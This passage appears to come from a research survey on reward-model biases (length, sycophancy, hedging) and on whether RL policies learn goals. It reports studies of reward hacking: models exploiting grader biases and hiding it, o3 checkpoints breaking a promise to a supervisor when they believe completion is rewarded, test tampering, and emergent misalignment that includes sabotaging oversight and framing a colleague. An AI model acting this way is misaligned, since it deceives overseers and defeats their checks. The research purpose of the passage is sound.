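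Plain supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers did not generalize in the same way. It increased exploitation of the trained biases, but exploitation of the held-out ones fell below its level after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their filter may have missed examples in which a held-out bias applied but the answer didn't exploit it. A model that imitates those answers learns not to exploit the bias. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so a pair in which neither exploits the bias provides no training signal about it. The result therefore doesn't establish that preference training instills goals while imitation instills habits.

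Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One feature was active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as adding a country's population, using needless decimals or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. The feature could be a shared mechanism behind these behaviours, but in the original Llama model it responded mostly to scientific and technical text, so its meaning is unclear. They didn't test whether turning it off would stop the behaviour.

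The researchers then told the model about new biases by showing it several news articles, one of which said that reward models had a certain preference. They asked it a question about a different article. For comparison, they attributed the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to follow the preference when the article attributed it to reward models, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. In a similar model based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, training widened the difference by 11 percentage points.

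The Llama model therefore exploits biases it learned about in training but hardly responds to new ones. A model with a general aim to please reward models should exploit both. The Llama model may have learned something narrower, such as acting on a known list of biases, or it may not have connected a preference described in a news article with its own grader.

Sheshadri and colleagues installed this behaviour deliberately. They supplied a list of biases, used instructions that named the aim, and selected answers that served it. Their results show that a language model can exploit biases it was never rewarded for exploiting, and can conceal this. The results don't show how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect, because the experiment would probably have come out the same way even if ordinary RLHF never had it.

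### Changing what a policy believes about its grader

Policies that nobody had trained to please a grader would be a better guide to how often this happens. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

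Højmark and colleagues wanted to change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognize a test. In some transcripts, a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and did the opposite. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the preference as a fact. The documents never showed a model acting on the preference, so the model had no such behaviour to imitate.

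The first version of the test changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time, and it failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, and adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply. The helpful policy that writes lists for its users would produce a misleading result in the same way.

They therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader favours some feature while the developer favours its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. Let $p_1$ be the proportion of the first copy's outputs that have the feature, and $p_2$ the proportion of the second copy's. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

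$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model's behavior agrees with the grader's preference. If a policy has only fixed habits, its two copies should behave alike and score near zero.

Most of the measurements used choices of coding style that don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints of o3 more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on more realistic programming tasks.

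In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted completed tasks.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
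|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did once it believed that completion is rewarded. Believing that honesty is rewarded nearly stopped the behaviour. This looks much more like an aim than a habit, since a habit of finishing tasks no matter what wouldn't depend on what the grader rewards.

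Højmark and colleagues also tested whether learning one trick for raising the reward makes a model more sensitive to its grader in general. They used two open models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Neither shift should have grown if the models had learned only this trick. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader sensitivity to the grader.

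This is the best evidence here that ordinary training can produce an aim to please the grader, but it doesn't show that length bias does so. The o3 results come from one training run, and coding tasks make it unusually clear that something is checking the work. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on simple rules about user satisfaction in conversation, where length bias has mainly been a concern. Their method could be applied there by teaching one copy of a verbose policy that graders like short answers and users like long ones, and teaching another copy the opposite.

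Later training may also reduce the effect. In a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader concludes that safety training is probably why the released o3 scored lower than two pre-release checkpoints. If so, it's unclear whether the training removed the aim or taught the model when not to show it.

The models' written reasoning doesn't establish their motives either. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities training, some of this reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

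### Does reward become something a policy wants?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the name "reward" misleadingly suggests something a policy wants. In the kind of reinforcement learning he discusses, reward changes the network so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish and pick it up, without the robot needing to think about reward.

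Turner argues that we shouldn't expect policies to pursue reward just because training selects them for getting high reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it didn't produce people who care mainly about that.

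Turner also asks why an early policy would think about reward at all. In a room with blue walls, it could just as well think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". But thinking about the grader, unlike thinking about the walls, can help a policy work out what will score well. A pretrained language model may also think about the grader from the start of reinforcement learning. Turner says in his essay that he hadn't yet analysed how pretraining would affect his argument.

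If Turner is right, a length-biased reward model makes padding more likely, but the policy need not take on the bias as a goal. This strengthens the case for distinguishing a cue in a scoring model from a goal in an agent. But Turner also expects capable agents to pursue things that accompanied reward in the past, such as having the rubbish put away. Length accompanies reward too, so a policy could learn it as a goal, much as a reward model learns it as a cue because it correlates with the labels. The two cases would then be more alike, though the policy would prefer length rather than reward.

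Redwood Research gives a reason to expect policies to pursue reward itself. A single motive that works in every training task gets reinforced in all of them. If training covers 1,000 kinds of task, ten times each, a trick that works in only one kind can be reinforced at most 10 times, but working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced 10,000 times. Turner allows that a broad range of tasks might have this effect. Still, Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such motives will arise.

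The goals of pleasing the grader and helping the user both apply to every task, so breadth alone doesn't favour either one. Pleasing the grader has an advantage only when the two goals lead to different behaviour, as they do when the reward is biased. Even then, a stable length bonus gives that goal little advantage over a habit of padding. If every grader adds 0.5 points for padding, a policy that always pads gets the full bonus, whether or not it has learned that graders reward padding.

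Suppose instead that half the graders add 0.5 points for padding and half subtract 0.5. A policy that always pads gains nothing on average, but one that identifies the kind of grader and pads only for those that reward it gains 0.25 points per answer. A habit could do equally well if the topic identified the kind of grader, for instance if all the graders of mathematics penalised padding. Otherwise the policy needs to infer what the grader favours. A large variety of biases might therefore favour an aim to please the grader over the habit that one consistent bias mostly favours.

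If this is right, we can't infer a policy's goal from the cue its reward model learned. A policy that pursues high scores would write longer answers for a reward model that favors length and shorter ones for a reward model that favors brevity, with the same goal in both cases. Length bias would then matter as one of many reward-model errors that let a policy score higher by attending to the grader.

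The o3 results don't refute Turner, because he is discussing a stronger claim. His "reward optimizer" reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes any policy whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it also completed the task, so the test didn't separate the two outcomes. One of their transcripts comes closer to doing so. A user asks for an odd number, but the model sees that the grader rewards even ones and disregards the request. But they chose that example for illustration, and it can't show how reliably the model would do this.

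Redwood Research proposes a more direct test of whether a policy has reward as a goal. Developers would honestly offer a model control over its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model whose only goal is its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers may then decide not to release it. The difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer.

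### Do networks have goals at all?

The table of three hypotheses assumes that a network's habits, preferences and aims are different things. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that there is any fact about a network's goal beyond its behaviour. They think networks learn many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and that people describe some of the resulting patterns as goals. They call this view goal reductionism.

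They contrast it with the idea that a network has a general ability to achieve goals and a separate slot that holds the current goal. This design would be inefficient because the network would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its current goal in case the goal changed. Training for particular tasks should instead favour networks that specialize.

Even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to pick plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than a scheme for blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery.

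Using a length-biased reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many answers works the same way. With more candidates, the selected answer would be longer, and perhaps very strange, but no part of the system would need to plan to produce longer text. On this view, extreme padding is weak evidence of a goal, even when selection is strong.

Goal reductionism also blurs the distinction between a cue and a goal. On this view, both describe how a network responds to its inputs, and a reward model's cue might be a fair model of one of a policy's heuristics. But the comparison then supports the less alarming conclusion that we should expect policies to carry over particular responses that training favoured, and have no reason to assume that a hidden goal unites them.

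Belrose and Pope illustrate their view with an old puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but it would also snap at other small black dots. They think it's a mistake to ask which of the two the frog is really aiming at, since selection only has to produce behaviour that works in the situations the frog is likely to meet. For AI systems, the hard part is knowing which situations those will be. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about its grader. A reductionist can accept that finding without attributing an inner goal to the checkpoint, but developers would still need to know how the model will behave when it believes nobody is grading it.

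## What have experiments on agents' own goals shown?

Games offer a cleaner test of goals than conversation does. Researchers can build a game in which two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, then change the game so that the goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues did this with four games, using small networks that learned by trial and error:

- In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the right-hand end. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.
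- In the cheese maze, the agent kept going to the corner where the cheese used to be.
- In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
- In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

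The end of the level, the corner and the colour all predicted the reward perfectly in training. The agents therefore had no reason to learn the intended goal instead, and these results show only which of two equally rewarded goals they learned. The keys are a closer match for length. A key is useful only for opening a chest, much as extra length is useful only if it carries information, and the agent kept collecting keys after they were no longer useful. Sometimes it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

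Whether these agents have goals or habits depends on what counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is better explained as heading for a target or as the behavior of a simple device reacting to whatever is in front of it. If the target explains the path better but the agent earns little reward, they call this goal misgeneralization. They tested the definition on artificial paths through a grid. A path that headed for the old goal from any starting point was almost certainly goal-directed by this definition, while one that followed a memorized route and otherwise wandered at random had a 7% probability of being goal-directed.

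This calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so running right in CoinRun could still be a habit rather than a goal. The agent in the cheese maze more plausibly has a goal, because it needs a new route to reach the corner of each unfamiliar maze.

Counting successes can also give a misleading picture of an agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

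### How often must the goals conflict in training?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents followed it far more often in the test. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and this was enough for the agent to follow it anywhere. The maze agent's preference for the corner was harder to remove. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

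Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the threshold more carefully in simplified versions of these games. They varied the share of training levels in which the goals conflict from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% for keys and chests, but only about 1% in a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish.

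Rare conflicts between the proxy and the intended goal may not be enough for training to rule out the proxy. Let $\alpha$ be the share of levels in which the goals conflict, and let 1 be the highest possible reward in a level. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly gets the best possible reward in the other levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best average. If $\alpha$ is 1%, training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may stop at an agent that ignores the cheese. This argument shows that such an outcome is possible, but it can't be used to predict which goal training will find.

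Training for longer helped somewhat. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels contained conflicts, agents gradually learned the intended goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When conflicts were rarer, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the alternative methods described below did after 200 million.

The dish game also directly tests availability. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only one dish grid, agents were fairly likely to learn the intended goal even if conflicts were rare. Adding copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went to the dish. The copies contained no new information, so they made the dish easier to use without making it a better predictor of the reward.

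Predictivity and availability therefore affect which goal an agent learns, as they affect which cue a classifier learns. This supports using cue learning in classifiers as a model of goal learning in agents. But agents still relied on the corner when it was right in 99% of levels, and mostly did not when it was right in 90%. Similarly, in the experiments on competing cues in classifiers, the easy cue was at most ten percentage points less predictive than the hard one. Length is a much weaker cue. The longer answer loses 44.3% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores still followed length closely.

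Part of the difference is that an agent in a maze can't go to the corner and the cheese at once, whereas a reward model can add a small bonus for length to a score that depends mostly on quality. The cheese is also easier to detect than quality, because a grid marks its position and nothing in an answer marks quality so plainly. An agent can therefore switch to the cheese as soon as the reward favours doing so, while a reward model that can't judge quality has nothing better than length to switch to.

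An earlier example predicted that changing a tenth of the training data might have a large effect on both kinds of network. That prediction therefore holds for the simplified cheese maze. The experiments discussed so far don't test it for length, because Singhal and colleagues balanced their whole datasets.

### Choosing levels by regret

If conflicts are rare, developers could look for them and train on them more often. They may not know what the proxy is, but they can look for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is the agent's regret. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with $V$ the average reward, it is

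$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses levels where the agent has high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose levels with the cheese far from the corner until the agent learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the agent and the adversary both optimize well. The best policy observes which level it is in and has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has at most $\varepsilon$ regret in any mixture of levels, including one in which the goals always conflict.

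One of the two practical versions tested keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. The other also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the cheese maze, both versions produced agents that followed the cheese when the goals conflicted in only 1% of levels, and some combinations worked at lower shares. When given the exact best reward for each level, the version with edits performed very well in all three games, even when the goals conflicted in only 1 level in 100,000.

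The methods can fail for two reasons. First, an adversary can't select conflicts that never come up, so when the share of conflicts was zero, it needed edits that could create them. Second, it needs a good estimate of the best possible reward. When the researchers didn't have an exact figure, they used the highest reward any attempt at the level had earned so far. In the keys-and-chests game, this estimate was too low in levels with few chests, because agents rarely earned a high reward by chance. There, the version with edits did worse than ordinary training.

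The adversary has to maximize regret because choosing levels with low reward doesn't work. In the cheese maze, an adversary that did this filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent learned nothing from these mazes because no agent can do well in them.

### Could the same method find misleading preference pairs?

A preference pair in which the shorter answer is better resembles a maze with the cheese away from the corner. Such pairs can teach a reward model to rely on quality rather than length, and the maze results suggest that developers should look for them when they are rare. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels where the goals conflict. In their mazes, eating the cheese earns the reward wherever the cheese is. Raters, however, may choose the longer answer even when the shorter one is better,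 and more pairs labeled that way would strengthen the length bias.

Random labelling mistakes also cause trouble. Imagine 1,000 comparisons in which the better answer is shorter in 100 cases, and raters pick the worse answer 20% of the time. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher disagrees with 260 labels. The shorter answer is better in only 80 of those pairs, and the raters made a mistake in the other 180. Choosing pairs by their loss would therefore mostly select bad labels, and since all 260 labels favour the shorter answer, the reward model might learn to score short answers higher even when they are worse.

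A pair with a wrong label is like a maze with unreachable cheese, because even a reward model that judges quality perfectly has a high loss on it, though not a high regret. To tell high loss from high regret, developers would need to know how well the best reward model could do on each pair. In the mazes, the researchers could find the best possible reward by computing the shortest path to the cheese. Developers have no such algorithm for the quality of an answer, which is why they need a reward model.

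The mazes are harder to learn from in one respect, because an agent has to reach the cheese to learn that it is rewarded, whereas a reward model is given both answers in every pair.

### The scorer and the agent can learn different proxies

Each CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow from the current situation. The critic's estimates guided the actor's training. Like a reward model, a critic is a network that learns to score and helps train a network that acts. It isn't a reward model, though, because it predicts a reward that the game supplies.

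Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's scores for 950 images from the game. The scores were much higher at the end of the level, peaking just before the wall there, and adding a coin made no noticeable difference. If the actor had learned the same proxy, it should have stopped at the wall even when the researchers made it passable. Instead, the actor ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

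In training, the wall and the right-hand direction always went together, so the critic could score the wall highly while the actor learned to move right. The two learned different things even though they shared most of their network, with only the output layers separate. A reward model and a policy are usually separate networks with different training tasks, so we have even less reason to expect the policy's goal to match the reward model's cue. Further training with the passable wall might have brought the actor closer to the critic, but the argument about goals is meant to predict how the policy behaves in situations that training didn't cover.

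### What else do language models learn from reward hacks?

The agents in these games were trained only on the game. A language model has already been trained on text about exams, cheating and punishment before reinforcement learning starts, so learning an exploit in one task might change how it behaves in others. Sheshadri and colleagues produced such an effect by training a model to seek high scores from reward models, but other researchers have trained models on exploits alone and then looked for wider changes.

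*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which the assistant exploits a flawed evaluation, on tasks that often had nothing to do with computers. The trained models also exploited evaluations in new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some became misaligned in other ways. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* trained a model only on its own high-scoring answers to tasks with flawed rewards. That model also became more likely to exploit the reward on datasets it hadn't trained on.

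Models can learn reward hacking even when it is rare in their training data. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the test that checks the solution. They record both whether the test passes and whether the mathematics is right, so they can measure hacking exactly. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained a hack, models learned it. Reinforcement learning then made hacking more common and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

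Training can make a rare hack common. Suppose a policy hacks in 1% of its attempts and these hacks always get the reward, while its honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. If training repeatedly imitates only the successful attempts, and the honest success rate stays the same, hacks make up 55% of attempts after four rounds. A policy that never tries the hack stays honest, however much reward the hack would earn. An initial hacking rate of 1% or zero is weak evidence of which goal the policy prefers.

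Learning to exploit rewards can lead to more serious changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared a version of o3-mini that had learned to do this with one that hadn't. Attempts to sabotage oversight rose in the first version and fell in the second.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used the company's real coding environments. The researchers told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to others, is called emergent misalignment.

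Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They left three vulnerabilities in a set of programming problems and tested the models with modified versions of Anthropic's six evaluations. As a control, they repeated the training with the vulnerabilities closed. The table gives the ranges for the runs they list in detail, four for each method:

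| How the model learned about the hacks | Average misalignment score | How often it framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt described the hacks but forbade them | 4.0–6.4% | 4–27% |
| About 70,000 synthetic documents described them | 5.7–12.8% | 15–65% |
| Both | 2.3–14.8% | 0–71% |

Most runs learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Neither of the two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family learned to hack with the documents alone, and the larger one became less misaligned in the combined condition. One of the most misaligned models also drifted slightly towards misalignment in the control, where there were no hacks to learn, so hacking may not explain all of its misalignment. Reading the documents raised two models' misalignment scores before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not found with its model.

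The scores also varied widely across tests. One model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of one set of questions. A single hidden goal might produce this pattern if framing a colleague served that goal, but several narrower tendencies would explain it at least as well. The experiment shows that learning to exploit a reward can affect other behaviour, but it doesn't identify a goal behind that behaviour.

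### How the framing of a hack changes the result

The effect of a reward hack can depend on the instructions about it in the training prompt. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove the request afterwards. Anthropic's study found that this reduced the wider misalignment even though the model still learned to hack.

*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) tested which requests for misbehaviour work best. Requests that produced more of the unwanted behaviour in the original model generally gave better protection against it. The correlation was 0.57 for reward hacking and 0.90 in a test where the model could rely on a misleading cue. One possible explanation, similar to gradient starvation, is that if the prompt already makes the model behave in the rewarded way, training puts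 less pressure on the model to change what it does without the prompt.

The exact wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code. Training prompts that mentioned "malice" almost eliminated the wider misalignment, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. The harmless instruction "You write secure code" could still bring the misalignment back at test time.

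*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured a similar relapse. Its model had learned to associate bad behaviour with an invented word for a quarantined environment. Without any cue suggesting that environment, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on tests similar to training and 0.17 on less familiar ones. Including the word "quarantine" in prompts raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.37, and "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised them. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were more likely to bring back the unwanted behaviour if they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This result is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

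The benefit may not appear in every model. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the prompt that invited hacking led to the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. But most misalignment rates were low and the uncertainty was wide, so this is weak evidence against the method.

If framing does have this effect, two policies can learn the same hack from the same reward and still behave differently elsewhere, so someone who knew exactly which cue the reward favoured couldn't tell from that which policy they had trained. This problem can't show up in the maze experiments, because an agent that has only seen mazes has no concept of cheating for a prompt to invoke.

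### What each kind of experiment offers

| Experiment | Realism | Are the cues known? | Can it test a goal in new situations? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on preferences | High, since developers use them in training | Partly, because length goes with information | No, because a reward model doesn't act | Billions of parameters and tens of thousands of comparisons |
| Classifiers with planted cues | Low | Yes | No | Mostly small networks |
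| Agents in games and mazes | Low | Mostly, though an agent may use a cue nobody considered | Yes, by separating the goals | Small networks and hundreds of millions of steps |
| Language models trained on reward hacks | Moderate, or high in a company's own environments | The hack is known, but not what the model associates with it | Partly, because several motives can explain the same behaviour | 7 to 120 billion parameters in the open reproduction |

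## Do findings about shallow, visible cues carry over to deeper, hidden ones?

A developer can plot answer length against score, see the bias and subtract a penalty. A reward model can also favour length without representing anything about the people who rated the answers. Safety researchers fear a different proxy, performing well for whoever is judging. A system needs some notion of the judge to pursue that proxy, and its outputs will look fine in any test that relies on the judge's verdict. Findings about length bias might therefore apply only to crude faults that developers can fix.

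This objection combines two kinds of depth, since a cue can be hard for a network to compute or hard for people to notice. Length is easy to compute and easy to notice, but other known biases are harder in one or both respects. One example is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, which nobody can recognize from the answer alone.

| Bias | What a network has to detect | How people could find it |
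|---|---|---|
| Length | The number of words | Count them |
| Format | Lists, headings or bold type | Look at the answer |
| Expressed confidence | Hedging phrases | Compare the same answer with and without a hedge |
| Sycophancy | Whether the answer agrees with the user | Ask the same question while stating different opinions |
| Persuasive error | Whatever makes a wrong answer convincing | Check the answer against an independent source of truth |

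Lambert treats verbosity, formatting and sycophancy as one family of biases in preference data that RLHF amplifies. If he is right, findings about length should also apply to at least some of the cues further down the table.

### Removing a bias by removing a direction

Fein and colleagues tried the same repair on several of these biases, which gives a rough test of whether they take a similar form inside a reward model. For each bias, they wrote examples with and without the feature in question. They ran both sets through the reward model and recorded its activations $h$, the list of numbers in the final layer just before the network computes the score. Then they subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

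$$d = \frac{\bar h_{with} - \bar h_{without}}{\lVert \bar h_{with} - \bar h_{without} \rVert}$$

This is a difference-of-means probe. The product $d \cdot h$ measures how far an answer lies along the direction $d$. To remove the bias, they subtracted that component from the activations, an operation known as projection:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(d \cdot h)\,d$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, nothing remains along $d$. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $r = w \cdot h + b$, the corrected score is

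$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w \cdot d)(d \cdot h)$$

Every answer thus gains or loses an amount proportional to its position along $d$. This can work well only if answers at the same position need the same adjustment.

That condition seems to hold for hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the older DeBERTa-based model to 30.6 for a small Skywork model. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain. After the projection, no model lost more than 1.8 points. The corrected models also favoured the unhedged answer more often on questions they had judged correctly than on those they had got wrong, so this preference carried some information about their reliability.

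The projection also narrowed the gap between verbose and concise correct answers. In some of the models, it reduced position bias, where a correct answer's score depends on its place in a list of options. On one set of mathematics questions, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa-based model's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after the projection. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% before these repairs and at least 69.3% after each one.

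Sycophancy was different because correcting it also removed useful agreement. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B". The reward models then sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model sided with a wrong user 36.5% of the time before the removal and 16.0% after it. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, the share that a correct suggestion fixed fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with a correct user and agreement with a wrong one look similar along this direction, although the first should be increased and the second reduced.

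Fein and colleagues also place model-specific style among the biases that resist a linear correction. They measured how probable an answer was under one language model, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations were weak, with an average size of about 0.1, though a few exceeded 0.2. A reader would hardly notice such a bias, and a reward model could have it without any information about its raters. All five reward models gave the highest scores to text that was relatively probable under the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They may have learned to favor that model's style, but the text may also have been better, in which case the correlation isn't a bias.

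### Are the deeper biases different in kind?

To check their classification, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate two sets of activations, removed the direction it used, and trained again. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The table gives the range of scores across the five reward models.

| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
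| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The two categories are less distinct than they appear. Removing one direction left a linear classifier with little information about style, much as it did for position. The tasks in the rows also differ in difficulty. The classifier only had to tell long answers from short ones for length, but for sycophancy it had to tell agreement with a correct user from agreement with an incorrect one. The equivalent test for length would be to separate useful detail from padding, and a linear classifier might fail at that too.

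Length may therefore look shallow partly because Fein and colleagues studied it on school mathematics problems. These need only short solutions, so a correction can remove the effect of extra length without losing much. But an answer about a medical treatment might need the extra length.

Linear repair had mixed results for confidence. When answers carried a label of low, medium or high confidence, a full projection doubled one reward model's ability to match the label to the answer's correctness. In two others it removed most of that ability, although a half-strength projection did no harm. Whether a linear repair works seems to depend on how often the feature is useful as well as how complicated it is.

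### A mild preference for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in human comparisons of answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer the human raters chose. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

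No single feature changed the chance of a rater choosing an answer by more than about 6 percentage points when the other features were held fixed. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. The preference for agreement was thus about as mild as the preference for length in WebGPT, though the WebGPT figure doesn't hold other features fixed.

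Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Some of this may be a preference for detail, since the sycophantic answers were also the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. But for the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most plausible, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

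This resembles the findings on length, where reward models that couldn't judge quality well relied on length instead. There is also some evidence that the network could distinguish sycophantic answers from truthful ones somewhat better than its ordinary scores suggested. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same network selected less sycophantic answers.

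Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but two kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

### Optimization amplifies whatever scores well

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization increases sycophancy. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief in a share $q$ of its answers. Let $m_A$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_C$ its average over the others. The best policy under the RLHF objective then changes the share by

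$$q^* - q = \frac{q(1-q)(m_A - m_C)}{q\,m_A + (1-q)\,m_C}$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_A$ is larger than $m_C$. With a strong KL penalty (a large $\beta$), this depends mainly on which group has the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can outweigh the rest.

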